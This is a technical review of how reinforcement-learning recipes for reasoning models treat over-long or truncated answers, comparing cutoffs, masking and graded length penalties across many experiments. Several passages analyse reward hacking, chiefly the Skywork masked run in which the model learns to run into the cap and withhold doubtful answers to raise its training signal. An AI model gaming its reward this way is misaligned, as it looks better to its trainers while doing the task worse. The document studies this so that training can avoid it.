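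The rise may also come partly from a change in which questions are included in the average. Dynamic sampling removes easy questions, whose answers are short, and it removes more of them as the model improves. Suppose answers to easy questions average 1,500 tokens and answers to hard ones average 3,300. A batch with 60% hard questions then averages 2,580 tokens, and a batch with only hard questions averages 3,300, even if no answer has become longer. The average length in training batches therefore can't show whether the model is writing longer answers to the same questions.

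Tests on fixed questions are better evidence. The team tested the 7B model on AIME 2024 every ten steps and describes the full recipe as reducing token use there while recovering accuracy. It mentions no later rise in token use. The finished model uses 1,634 tokens on MATH and 3,230 on the harder AIME, with no cutoff near either length. So the curves show that a model trained with a cutoff can still use most of its allowance on hard questions, not that it fills the allowance on every question.

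### Rewarding only the successes

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* simplifies the cutoff further. It samples rollouts from the current model, keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and trains the model to imitate them. It therefore excludes over-long rollouts from the update, as masking does, but it also excludes wrong answers.

This might seem much gentler than punishing overruns. On average it is nearly the same update. When the model imitates its successes, their probability rises, and because probabilities sum to 1, the probability of everything else falls. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards, as GRPO does, mainly makes the update less noisy. The equivalence holds only when the rollouts come from the model's own current probabilities, which fits the paper's finding that sampling at a temperature other than 1.0 makes training collapse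 or over-shorten the answers. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and 1.0 leaves the probabilities as they are.)

The results resemble those of *DLER*. The 1.5B model's average output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7B model's average output fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. Lowering the limit to 3,000 tokens reduced accuracy slightly, and raising it to 4,000 brought no clear gain over 3,500.

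With the limit removed, the 7B model averaged 4,039 tokens on AIME 2025, more than any answer it had imitated during training. The paper interprets this as a sign of generalization, since accuracy was 40.0%, slightly above the original model's 38.6%. The longer answers also mean that the model learned to reason more concisely but not to stop by 3,500 tokens.

One of the paper's failed runs shows how easily a hard limit can go wrong. When the loss averaged over the tokens within each answer, length and accuracy both dropped to near zero after about 250 steps. The reason is visible in the formula. Without negative advantages, dividing each success by its length makes the model maximize

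$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{L}\right]$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is its length. A guess of 10 tokens that is right 5% of the time scores 0.005. A careful answer of 2,000 tokens that is always right scores 0.0005. Guessing wins by a factor of ten. Dividing every answer by the same number, the longest length in the batch, fixed the problem.

### Three problems in one allowance

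*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead applies one limit to three problems together. The model solves them in a single response of at most 5,120 tokens. That is about 1,700 tokens per problem, roughly a third of what it normally used. The reward depends on how many of the three answers are correct. If the first two problems take 4,500 tokens, only 620 remain for the third.

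This is milder than an ordinary cutoff because a response that reaches the limit during the third problem keeps its credit for the first two. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) points out that extra reasoning under a shared limit lowers the reward only if it crowds out another answer, whereas a per-token penalty lowers it for every token. Suppose 300 more tokens raise the chance of solving one of three problems by six percentage points, and the answers to the other two still fit within the limit. The expected share of correct answers then rises by 0.02, and nothing offsets this gain.

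Training used 3,000 sets of three problems, with four rollouts per set. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on one problem at a time, with up to 32,768 tokens. JustRL, a 1.5B model, used 40% to 63% fewer tokens than before. Its accuracy rose on three tests but fell on AIME 2025, from 40.0% to 33.3%, and on MATH-500, from 91.4% to 87.6%. A 4B Qwen model, trained with an allowance of 8,000 tokens, used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and scored higher on all five tests, rising from 70.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the Qwen model solved four more than before and JustRL solved two fewer.

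The paper's larger claim, that hard constraints are fundamentally better than soft penalties, rests on one comparison. In the main runs, the reward was 2 points times the share of correct answers, plus 1 point if all three answers appeared in the required format. For the comparison, the team subtracted a penalty equal to the response's length divided by the maximum, so a full-length response lost 1 point. They tried this with accuracy worth 2 points and then 5. In both runs, responses became very short and accuracy fell to zero.

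Could the weights explain the collapse? The table applies the formulas to four possible responses, taking the maximum as 5,120 tokens.

| Response | No penalty | Penalty, accuracy worth 2 | Penalty, accuracy worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong guesses, 100 tokens in all | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One problem solved, then truncated | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two problems solved, then truncated | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
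| All three solved in 5,000 tokens | 3.00 | 2.02 | 5.02 |

In the first penalized run, three instant guesses earned more reward than two solved problems followed by a truncation. Early in training, when the model typically used three times its allowance, truncations must have been common, so the weights favored guessing. The same weights also discourage useful work, since the 300 extra tokens from the earlier example would gain 0.04 points for accuracy but lose 0.06 for length.

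The second run is harder to explain this way. With accuracy worth 5 points, each solved problem earns 1.67, more than any saving in length can bring, so a rollout scores highest by solving all three. But when all four rollouts in a group solve the same number of problems in the right format, their rewards differ only by length, however much accuracy is worth. As accuracy falls, more groups contain four complete failures, and the pressure to shorten grows. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, warn of the same risk in agentic routing, where GRPO may reinforce the cheapest failure if a whole group fails.

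A smaller penalty might have avoided this. The advantage formula in Yang and colleagues doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.1 would have made the pressure in tied groups ten times weaker. They report no run with a smaller weight, and none that penalizes length only in correct answers. The penalty also seems to have been added on top of the 5,120-token allowance. If so, both sides of the comparison had a hard limit. The caption for the reported curves also describes accuracy rewards as going negative, which the accuracy formula doesn't allow.

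The experiment shows that one linear penalty, applied at full weight and to wrong answers too, can ruin training, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Training with the *DLER* recipe succeeded with Laser, L1-Max and the cosine penalty, and training in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* collapsed under a hard limit with no explicit length penalty. In both collapses, short answers had an advantage that didn't depend enough on whether they were right.

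### The case against training on a hard limit

Zhang and colleagues disagree and call training on a hard limit "inherently unstable". They train a router, a small model that decides at each step of a long task whether an expensive or a cheap language model should act. For users with a fixed spending limit, the obvious approach would be to give zero reward when the cost, rather than the number of tokens, exceeds the limit.

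They give several reasons against giving zero reward beyond the limit. Only attempts that succeed within the budget earn anything, and these may be rare on long tasks, so the training updates become very noisy. Two almost identical attempts on either side of the limit get completely different rewards. The router also has to learn when to spend as well as how much. With 20 steps and at most five expensive calls, there are 21,700 possible schedules. The best choice also depends on how much money is left, so a router that ignores this can't act optimally. An algorithm that raises the penalty on spending until the router stays within the limit may push it into always choosing the cheap model before it has learned what the expensive one is good for.

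The first two points apply directly to token caps, and the all-zero groups in *DLER* are an example of the first. But the objection is theoretical. Zhang and colleagues don't report training a router on a hard limit, and other models have trained for hundreds of steps under a zero-reward cutoff without becoming unstable, though they could already solve many of their training problems within the cap. The objection is strongest when a model almost never succeeds within the limit at the start of training. In that case, a developer could begin with a looser cap and tighten it, as ThinkPrune does.

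The alternative is to train the router with a soft charge on cost and enforce the limit only during use, by switching to the cheap model once the money runs out. When the team tried this, no single charge suited both a small and a large budget. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a router trained with a high charge solved 54.2% of tasks when it could make five expensive calls, compared with 48.0% for one trained with a low charge. With 15 calls, the low-charge router solved 60.0%, while the high-charge one solved 55.5% and left almost half of its expensive calls unused.

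### Softening the edge

Some rewards keep a threshold but don't treat a long correct answer as a failure. Laser uses a step function based on a target length. In a simple version, a correct answer might earn 1.5 points below the target and 1 point above it, while a wrong answer earns 0. A long correct answer still earns more than a wrong one, but training on a group of correct answers that fall on both sides of the target will still make the long ones less likely.

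*HMPO* (2026) argues that the base reward should be removed because it makes the signal for brevity less direct. Its method multiplies the accuracy reward by a length reward that falls along a cosine curve and reaches zero for answers beyond an adaptive budget. A guess gains nothing from being short unless it is correct, which removes the incentive that probably ruined Yang and colleagues' penalized runs. But a correct answer past the budget earns the same as a wrong one, which is also the main fault of the cutoff.

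A developer can also interrupt the model when its reasoning reaches the limit. The software inserts a short text that ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer. The model answers from what it has worked out so far, and the checker scores the answer as usual. The inserted text should be left out of the loss because the model didn't write it. A model that had almost finished its reasoning has a fair chance of earning the reward, while one stuck in a loop will probably still give a wrong answer. Groups in which all 16 answers score zero should also become rarer.

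But interruption weakens the incentive to finish. Suppose a model could stop now and be right 58% of the time. If it continues, it will be right 60% of the time when it finishes, but one attempt in ten will hit the limit first. If those attempts get zero reward, continuing earns 0.54 on average, so stopping is better. If they are instead interrupted and are right half the time, continuing earns 0.59, so continuing is better. A model trained this way may come to rely on the interruption and run on when nobody interrupts it. A developer could reduce this risk by giving less reward for correct interrupted answers. With half the reward, which *FrogNano* gives to solved tasks that hit a limit, continuing would earn 0.565 and stopping would again be better.

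## Leaving truncated answers out of the update

Masking removes truncated rollouts from the update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for hitting the cap. Supporters argue that a cut-off answer is poor evidence about the reasoning in it. Critics reply that without a penalty, the model has no incentive to stay under the cap. Experimental results also conflict, partly because developers use "masking" for two different calculations.

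### What a zero reward punishes

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how scoring truncated rollouts as failures can distort training. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. About 40% of its rollouts hit the cap at first. Accuracy on the training questions rose from the start, at first because more rollouts finished within the cap. Accuracy among the rollouts that finished fell sharply over the first 100 steps.

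The team explains this by splitting the average reward into two factors:

$$J = p\,q$$

Here $p$ is the share of rollouts that finish within the cap and $q$ is the accuracy of those that finish. Suppose 60% finish and half of them are right, so $J = 0.30$. If 80% finish and 45% of them are right, $J = 0.36$. Training counts this as progress, although each finished answer is less likely to be right. (The fall in $q$ may exaggerate the harm, because the rollouts that newly fit under the cap probably come from harder questions.)

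Truncated rollouts can also contain completed work. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software projects, with up to 150 turns to read files, edit them and run tests. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, tokens or time before the model submitted anything. When the team tested the code left by these attempts, 24.3% of them had solved the problem. So roughly 5% of all attempts had succeeded but received zero reward. Often the model had kept writing and rewriting tests when it could have submitted its fix. With unfinished attempts scored zero, the average training reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

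Song and colleagues did mask one kind of failure. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated copy of the software project, and sometimes a hardware or storage fault stops the container from starting. The model can't influence such faults, so it would learn nothing useful from those attempts. It is less clear whether to mask a truncated attempt, because the model's own choices made it long.

### The case against masking

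The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, calls masking an anti-pattern. Masked training improves the model on a selected subset of its outputs, but users get all of them, including answers that run too long or repeat themselves. Masking a looping answer also prevents it from training the model against looping. If masked training does make answers shorter, that is a side effect, because the reward does not favor shorter answers.

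Masking also removes more rollouts from hard questions than from easy ones, because harder questions usually need longer reasoning. The size of this bias depends on the mix of questions and on the model's current answer lengths, and both change during training. kalomaze argues that this makes the bias very hard to predict.

According to the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, most of the experiments in *DAPO*, including the best one, ran without the filter because it "somehow" overlaps with the graded overlong penalty. kalomaze objects that the penalty trains the model to prefer shorter correct answers, while the filter only removes the longest ones. The two can work well together if the penalty shortens answers until the filter rarely applies, but kalomaze adds that many public versions of the recipe leave the penalty out.

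kalomaze's essay gives Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt at an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, as an example of masking gone wrong. Its developers called masking "essential to stability", then found that rewards kept rising while test scores got worse. They later reported that raising the batch from 32 to 128 questions had solved the problem. kalomaze reads their graphs differently, because one run with 128 questions also seemed to be heading for a decline, while a run with 64 had held up. kalomaze admits that the runs differed in too many ways to prove that masking was to blame, so Open-R1 is weak evidence against it.

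As alternatives, kalomaze suggests scoring truncated rollouts as failures, using the graded penalty alone, or first training the model to imitate its shorter correct answers.

### Masked rollouts can still count in the average

kalomaze makes a more technical objection too. In *DAPO*-style masking, the software computes the advantages before it drops the truncated rollouts, so they still count in the group's average. kalomaze considers this a second bias on top of the selection.

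This order of steps is common but not universal in published formulas. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding models, computes the average over all rollouts and then sets the masked advantages to zero. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to repair scientific software, deliberately keeps truncated attempts in the average, on the grounds that the reward is informative even when the tokens aren't. The Skywork team tried masking both before and after computing the average.

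This supposed second bias partly offsets the first. To see why, take a single question with the same $p$ and $q$ as before, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Masking keeps only the finished rollouts and subtracts a baseline $b$ from their rewards. Averaged over many rollouts, the update then moves the model in the direction

$$\nabla(pq) - b\,\nabla p$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change to the model that raises a quantity fastest. If the truncated rollouts stay in the average, $b = pq$. If the software recomputes the average over finished rollouts, $b = q$. Expanding $\nabla(pq)$ into $q\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla q$ gives the following weights:

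| Rule | Weight on finishing more often | Weight on more accurate finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-reward cutoff | $q$ | $p$ |
| Masking, truncated rollouts kept in the average | $q(1-p)$ | $p$ |
| Masking, average recomputed | 0 | $p$ |

When 60% of rollouts finish and half of those are right, the weight on finishing is 0.5 without masking, 0.2 if masked rollouts still count toward the average reward, and 0 if the average is recomputed without them. Keeping truncated rollouts in the average therefore preserves 40% of the pressure to finish, though that pressure weakens as truncation becomes rarer. The claim that masking creates no pressure to finish is true only when the average is recomputed.

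That version can teach a model to run into the cap. Suppose the model has reached an answer with a 40% chance of being right. If half of the finished rollouts are right, giving this answer has an average advantage of $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, while continuing to the cap has an advantage of 0. Training then favours continuing, which makes the finished answers more accurate because the model withholds the doubtful ones. With the truncated rollouts included in the average, the baseline is only 0.3 and the same answer has an average advantage of +0.1.

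The Skywork team's experiment matches these predictions. It compared no masking with both kinds of masking on the same distilled model, using 16 rollouts per question. Without masking, truncation fell quickly. When the average left out the truncated rollouts, the finished answers became more accurate, but truncation rose steadily and total accuracy on the training questions fell. The team describes this as apparent reward hacking, meaning the model raises its training signal without doing the task better. When the truncated rollouts stayed in the average, the results were in between.

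All three versions scored the same on the 2024 AIME when the team let them write up to 32,000 tokens. They differed mainly in how many tokens they used. After the 8,000-token stage without masking, the model averaged about 5,400 tokens under the longer limit, down from 12,500 before training, with similar accuracy. When the team then raised the training cap to 16,000 tokens, both length and accuracy went up again. The team therefore left masking out of its final recipe.

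### Masking under longer caps

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared masking truncated answers with punishing them at four successive length caps. Their 7-billion-parameter model had first learned to imitate answers by DeepSeek-R1. Masking clearly helped at a cap of 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of the model's answers were too long at first. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained without masking did better.

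The table shows the results of the last stage, which trained only on mathematics. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The columns give the maximum answer length allowed in the test.

| Test | Masked, 32,000 | Not masked, 32,000 | Masked, 64,000 | Not masked, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
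| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on AIME are small. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0, and a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The three-point gap on the newer programming problems is harder to attribute to chance, and all eight comparisons differ in the same direction. The paper's explanation is that punishing truncation makes the model more concise, so more of its answers fit within the length cap.

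An earlier argument for masking was that it prepares a model for longer limits in later use. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes this claim to *DeepCoder*, a project that trained a coding model with the filter. The table supports the claim only in part. Doubling the limit raised the masked model's score by 2.2 points on each AIME and the unmasked model's by 1.6 and 1.3, so the masked model gained more from the longer limit in mathematics but still scored lower.

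Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison of training techniques from Alibaba. They tested Qwen3-8B and its base version, which had been trained only on raw text. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, masking helped substantially and made answers shorter than in unmasked training. With a cap of 20,000, it helped little and made answers longer.

The Alibaba team also checked what the mask removed by searching backwards from the end of each truncated rollout for repeated text. At 20,000 tokens, more of the filtered rollouts were repeating themselves or failing to stop. This makes sense, since a sound argument is more likely to fit under a higher cap, while a loop will exceed any cap. Masking at the higher cap therefore spares fewer good rollouts and more bad ones from being penalized.

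A second finding in *Tricks or Traps?* seems to contradict kalomaze. When Qwen3-8B was trained without masking, the share of truncated rollouts that repeated themselves grew over time. With masking, it fell substantially. *Tricks or Traps?* concludes that masking helps the model learn when to end an answer. But the share also falls if more rollouts that don't repeat themselves reach the cap. For example, ten looping rollouts are 50% of 20 truncated rollouts but 25% of 40. Since masked training at the higher cap produced longer answers, the falling share alone doesn't show that the model looped less.

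### Masking only some truncated rollouts

Li and colleagues masked only some truncated rollouts when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems, with a default cap of about 8,000 tokens. Their conditional masking drops from the update a random share of the truncated rollouts in which the checker hasn't found a wrong answer and the last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. All other truncated rollouts keep their zero reward.

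When the team masked more rollouts, answers grew faster and settled at a length closer to the cap, and their variety declined faster. With heavy masking, test performance rose quickly, peaked and then fell. With less masking, it rose for longer and reached a higher peak. Conditional masking was more stable than complete masking or none, and it ended with the best performance.

The growth towards the cap fits the weights above. This team keeps masked rollouts in the average, so the pressure to finish is $q(1-p)$, which is close to zero while nearly all rollouts finish. Answers can therefore lengthen until many of them hit the cap. But the weights don't explain why masking 30% of the eligible rollouts made answers grow about as fast as masking all truncated ones. If 10% of rollouts hit the cap, the same calculation leaves 73% of the pressure to finish with the 30% mask, and only 10% when all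 truncated rollouts are masked. Some other mechanism must have contributed to the growth.

The test for loops is also weak. Comparing the last 128 tokens with the previous 128 detects a loop only if its length divides 128 exactly. A 50-token sentence repeated over and over passes as non-repetitive, because the second block starts at a different point in the sentence. The mask probably excluded from the update many looping answers that the team meant to penalize.

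With the complete method, a smaller Qwen3 model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens solved 23.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 20.4% for a *DAPO*-style baseline. When the team doubled the limit for the test, the method's score rose to 24.0% and the baseline's stayed the same. The method also changes how randomly the model samples its tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the mask.

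### Agents that work over many turns

The strongest result in favour of masking comes from Geng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair defects in two scientific programs, the plasma simulation LAPS and an ocean model. After each attempt, the software compiled the code, ran the simulation and gave a score between 0 and 1. The team masked attempts that ran out of turns or tokens but kept them in the group average. They also switched off DAPO's length penalty, reasoning that long attempts reflect difficult repairs.

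After 30 training steps, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for LAPS and from 0.286 to 0.571 for the ocean model. The tests were small (14 and 21 tasks, respectively), and the instructions included which line contained the defect and what kind of change it needed. The team didn't measure how much the results varied between runs.

A run without the mask improved at first and then fell below its starting score. The model learned to write less than a third as many tokens per turn. It got less done in each turn, so it needed more turns and hit the turn limit more often. Attempts that hit the turn limit also scored zero, which pushed the model towards even shorter turns. Averaging the loss over all tokens made this worse because it gave the longest attempts the most weight.

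The masked run learned to finish more often. On LAPS, the share of truncated attempts fell from 39.5% in the first five steps to 6.6% in the last five, while the average score of completed attempts rose from 0.683 to 0.883. If truncated attempts count as zero, these figures imply an overall score of about 0.41 at the start and 0.82 at the end, close to the reported 0.427 and 0.828. The higher completion rate alone would have raised the score to about 0.64, and better repairs alone to about 0.53. Finishing more often therefore contributed more, even though the update never penalized a truncated attempt. This was possible because the team kept those attempts in the average. Tokens per turn rose slightly, so the model did not finish more often by writing less per turn.

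Song and colleagues solved their version of the problem by having their software submit the code as it stands when an attempt hits a limit. A working fix then earns half the normal reward. Reward rose steadily, and the model came to use more turns. Reinforcement learning with this rule raised the share of bugs the model fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 57.8% to 61.4%. Forced submission keeps the information that masking discards, but it works only on tasks where unfinished work can pass the tests.

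### When the mask removes most of the batch

Masking can also leave too little to learn from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which a large share of the rollouts were legitimately long and routinely hit the cap. The recommended setting masked them all. Each group then had too few rollouts left for their rewards to differ, so most advantages were zero and the reward stopped improving. Nothing in the loss revealed the cause. In such cases, Verma recommends raising the cap or turning the mask off, and always checking what share of the batch a setting discards.

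Suppose 75% of rollouts hit the cap and the rest are evenly split between right and wrong. In a group of eight, the finished rollouts include both right and wrong answers only 41% of the time. If the software recomputes the average over finished rollouts alone, the other 59% of groups contribute nothing. If truncated rollouts receive zero reward instead, a group needs only one correct answer and one failure of any kind, which happens in 66% of groups. Masking the truncated rollouts but keeping them in the average also gets a signal from those 66%. Verma's account covers a single project and doesn't give the model, the cap or the exact share of truncated rollouts, but the mechanism follows from the arithmetic.

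### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments by the features that might explain their disagreement.

| Experiment | Task | Cap and initial truncation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Single answers, mathematics | 8,000 tokens, about 40% | Same accuracy with or without masking; shorter answers without |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Single answers, mathematics | 8,000 tokens, about 30%; later up to 32,000 | Masking helped at 8,000 and probably hurt slightly at 32,000 |
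| *Tricks or Traps?* | Single answers, mathematics | 8,000 to 20,000 tokens | Masking helped at 8,000 and did little at 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Single answers, programming | 8,000 tokens by default | Fast rise, then decline; partial masking worked best |
| Geng and colleagues | Agents, scientific code | Limits on turns and tokens, 34% to 40% | Improvement with masking, collapse without |
| Song and colleagues | Agents, software bugs | 150 turns and 108,000 tokens, about 20% | Collapse under zero reward; half reward for forced submissions worked |
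| Verma | Long reasoning | A large share | Learning stalled with masking |

The share of truncated rollouts doesn't explain much by itself about whether masking helps. The Skywork and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* models both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained under a cap of 8,000 tokens, with about a third of their rollouts truncated. One team found that masking clearly improved accuracy, while the other found no gain. LAPS had almost the same share as Skywork, but its training collapsed without a mask. The share matters mainly when it is very high, because masking then leaves hardly any groups to compare.

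The difference between those two mathematics experiments remains unexplained. The questions may have contributed, since *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used fairly simple ones in its first stage, most of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A truncated rollout on such a question could be a sound but wordy solution. The early gain may not last. Models trained for 1,200, 1,600 or 2,300 steps in the first stage differed slightly at the end of it but reached similar scores after the next stage.

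A better explanation is that the right treatment depends on what the truncated rollouts contain. Masking should help if they are mostly sound, and punishment should help if they are mostly loops. The results at low and high caps fit this, as do the repetition counts in *Tricks or Traps?*. The mix also varies greatly between tasks, so a rule that suits one can be wrong for another. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which AI agents carry out research on training methods, one agent inspected its model's truncated answers and found loops in 46 of 486 on mathematics, 238 of 292 on logic puzzles and 331 of 351 on programming.

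Those counts come from tests in which the software always picked the most probable token. As in the experiments by Pipis and colleagues, rollouts sampled with some randomness rarely looped, and training on them with ordinary GRPO didn't reduce the loops in the tests. Masking and punishment can't affect loops that don't occur in training, so the agent generated a quarter of its training rollouts without randomness.

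The evidence on the content of truncated rollouts is still indirect, because none of these experiments reliably separated sound rollouts from loops, then masked the sound ones and punished the loops. A developer could measure the mix by letting a sample of truncated rollouts continue and counting how many reach a correct answer. Song and colleagues did something similar when they tested the abandoned code.

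*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* recommends punishing truncation in later stages of training but not in early ones. In its experiment, however, the cap rose and the questions became harder from stage to stage, and each stage after the first started from a model trained with masking. *Tricks or Traps?* started from the same two models at each cap and still found that masking helped less at higher caps, so the cap seems to matter whatever the stage. Li and colleagues observed a rise and then a decline at a fixed cap, which suggests that masking may become harmful over time. Whether switching it off at the peak would prevent the decline is conjecture.

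Masking can work without another length penalty. *DAPO* reports a gain from its filter before it adds its graded length penalty, and Geng and colleagues got their improvement with that penalty switched off. kalomaze's argument for combining masking with a penalty is plausible, but none of the experiments in the table varied the two separately.

The evidence for a difference between single answers and agents is stronger. Training collapsed in both agent experiments when truncated attempts earned zero, while the Skywork model trained stably under the same rule. Agents face several limits at once, so a model that saves tokens can run out of turns, as happened with LAPS. Agents also do useful work well before they finish. Still, two agent projects are a small sample, and they differ from the mathematics experiments in model, group size and how they compute advantages.

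The evidence is most direct for the choice of average, because the Skywork team changed only that between runs. It explains why truncation rose in one of Skywork's masked runs and fell in the masked run on LAPS. It doesn't explain when masking improves accuracy, since all of Skywork's versions scored the same on AIME 2024 when they had enough tokens to finish their answers.

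## Graded penalties near the limit and from the first token

A zero-reward cutoff penalizes a rollout only after it exceeds the cap. A graded penalty starts earlier, while the model can still finish and keep most of the reward. Some graded penalties start in the last fifth of the allowed length and others at the first token. The starting point largely determines whether the penalty falls mostly on easy or hard questions.

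### What *DAPO* measured

*DAPO* introduced the graded overlong penalty in March 2025. The paper trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers. It started from plain GRPO, added one technique at a time, and tested each version on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
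| + masking of truncated rollouts | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping bound | 38 |
| + graded overlong penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47 with twice as many training steps, so the complete recipe clearly works. The table is weaker evidence about any single component. The graded penalty's three points are the difference between two runs that both had the higher clipping bound, so they don't show what the penalty would add to plain GRPO or what the complete recipe would lose without it. The difference is also small relative to the noise. Each score is based on 960 answers, so sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 2.2 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. *DAPO* lists a single score per version and warns that small changes in data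 or settings can grow into large deviations during training.

The order of the rows also matters because the techniques interact. The team measured the penalty before adding dynamic sampling, when the penalty still acted on groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. The finished recipe discards those groups, so the penalty has less to act on than in the run that scored 41.

It's also unclear whether masking stayed on once the penalty was added. If it did, truncated rollouts remained outside the loss, and the penalty acted directly only on rollouts that finished inside the buffer. If it didn't, every truncated rollout got a reward of −2 and counted in full. According to verl's documentation, the best run, which scored 50, did not use masking, but this doesn't settle whether the run that scored 41 did. If the team switched masking off when it added the penalty, the three points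 measure the effect of replacing masking with the penalty.

*DAPO* presents the penalty as a way to reduce reward noise, since a plain cutoff can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. The reward still drops by 2 points at the cap, because a correct answer that just fits earns 0 instead of +1 and a truncated rollout earns −2 instead of −1. But the penalty also lowers the reward gradually as a rollout approaches the cap, which can keep rollouts from reaching it.

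Suppose the lengths of a model's answers to one question are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 15,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000. Only 0.3% of answers reach the cap of 20,480 tokens, so about one in twenty groups of 16 contains a truncated rollout. But 24% of answers, or about four per group, reach the buffer. The model therefore gets regular feedback about length on a question where a plain cutoff would almost never apply.

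### Easy questions and hard ones

The buffer in *DAPO* is in the same position for every question. A developer can instead set a budget for each question and penalize only the reasoning that exceeds it. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lowers the reward of a correct answer in proportion to how far its reasoning exceeded such a budget. A per-token penalty needs neither a buffer nor a budget because it applies from the first token.

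The table applies these designs to an easy question, which all eight rollouts answer correctly, and a hard one, which two of eight answer correctly. It shows how much less reward a longer correct answer gets than a shorter one, as a share of the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers. In the second row, an answer twice as long as the budget loses 0.2 points. In the last two rows, an answer as long as the cap loses 0.2 points at the full penalty rate.

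| Where the deduction begins | Easy question, 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000 | Hard question, 18,432 tokens instead of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In a buffer, the last fifth of a 20,480-token cap | 0% | 25% |
| Beyond a budget for each question (here 3,000 and 18,000 tokens) | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| At the first token, same rate for every question | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| At the first token, rate multiplied by the share of correct rollouts | 2.0% | 1.6% |

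A penalty buffer near the length limit falls entirely on hard questions. It can discourage very long answers, but it does nothing to shorten a 4,000-token answer to a question that needs 500. A flat penalty per token also affects hard questions more, because their answers vary more in length. Per-question budgets put more pressure on easy questions, but they require estimating in advance how much reasoning each question needs.

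The rule in the last row, called ALP, estimates difficulty from the model's own results. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward as

$$r_i = c_i - \beta\, L_i \,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where acc is the share of correct rollouts for that question and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. The minimum of $1/G$ keeps a small penalty in place when no rollout succeeds. The percentages in the table understate the pressure on easy questions if the software divides by the standard deviation.

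Another rule they tested compares each correct answer with the average length of correct answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation longer than average receives 73% of the maximum deduction, and one that much shorter receives 27%. The deduction is the same whether the standard deviation is 300 tokens or 3,000, so hard questions aren't penalized more merely because their answers are longer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar comparison, scaled by difficulty, and adds a fixed reward of −1 for any response over the maximum length, treating it as a worse failure than a wrong answer.

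Both rules penalize only correct answers, as does the simplest per-token penalty, which gives a correct answer a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that combining length and correctness in this way often lowers performance, and gives two causes, one of which is a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

A length penalty can weaken the training signal most on questions where successes are rare and long. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.2 points per 10,000 tokens from the reward for a correct answer, and only one of eight rollouts solves a hard question, using 10,000 tokens. Without division by the standard deviation, that rollout's advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.7, a loss of 20%. On an easy question that seven of eight rollouts solve in 2,000 tokens each, the advantage of a correct answer falls by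 only 4%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this problem, because the only correct rollout in a group of eight then gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever its length.

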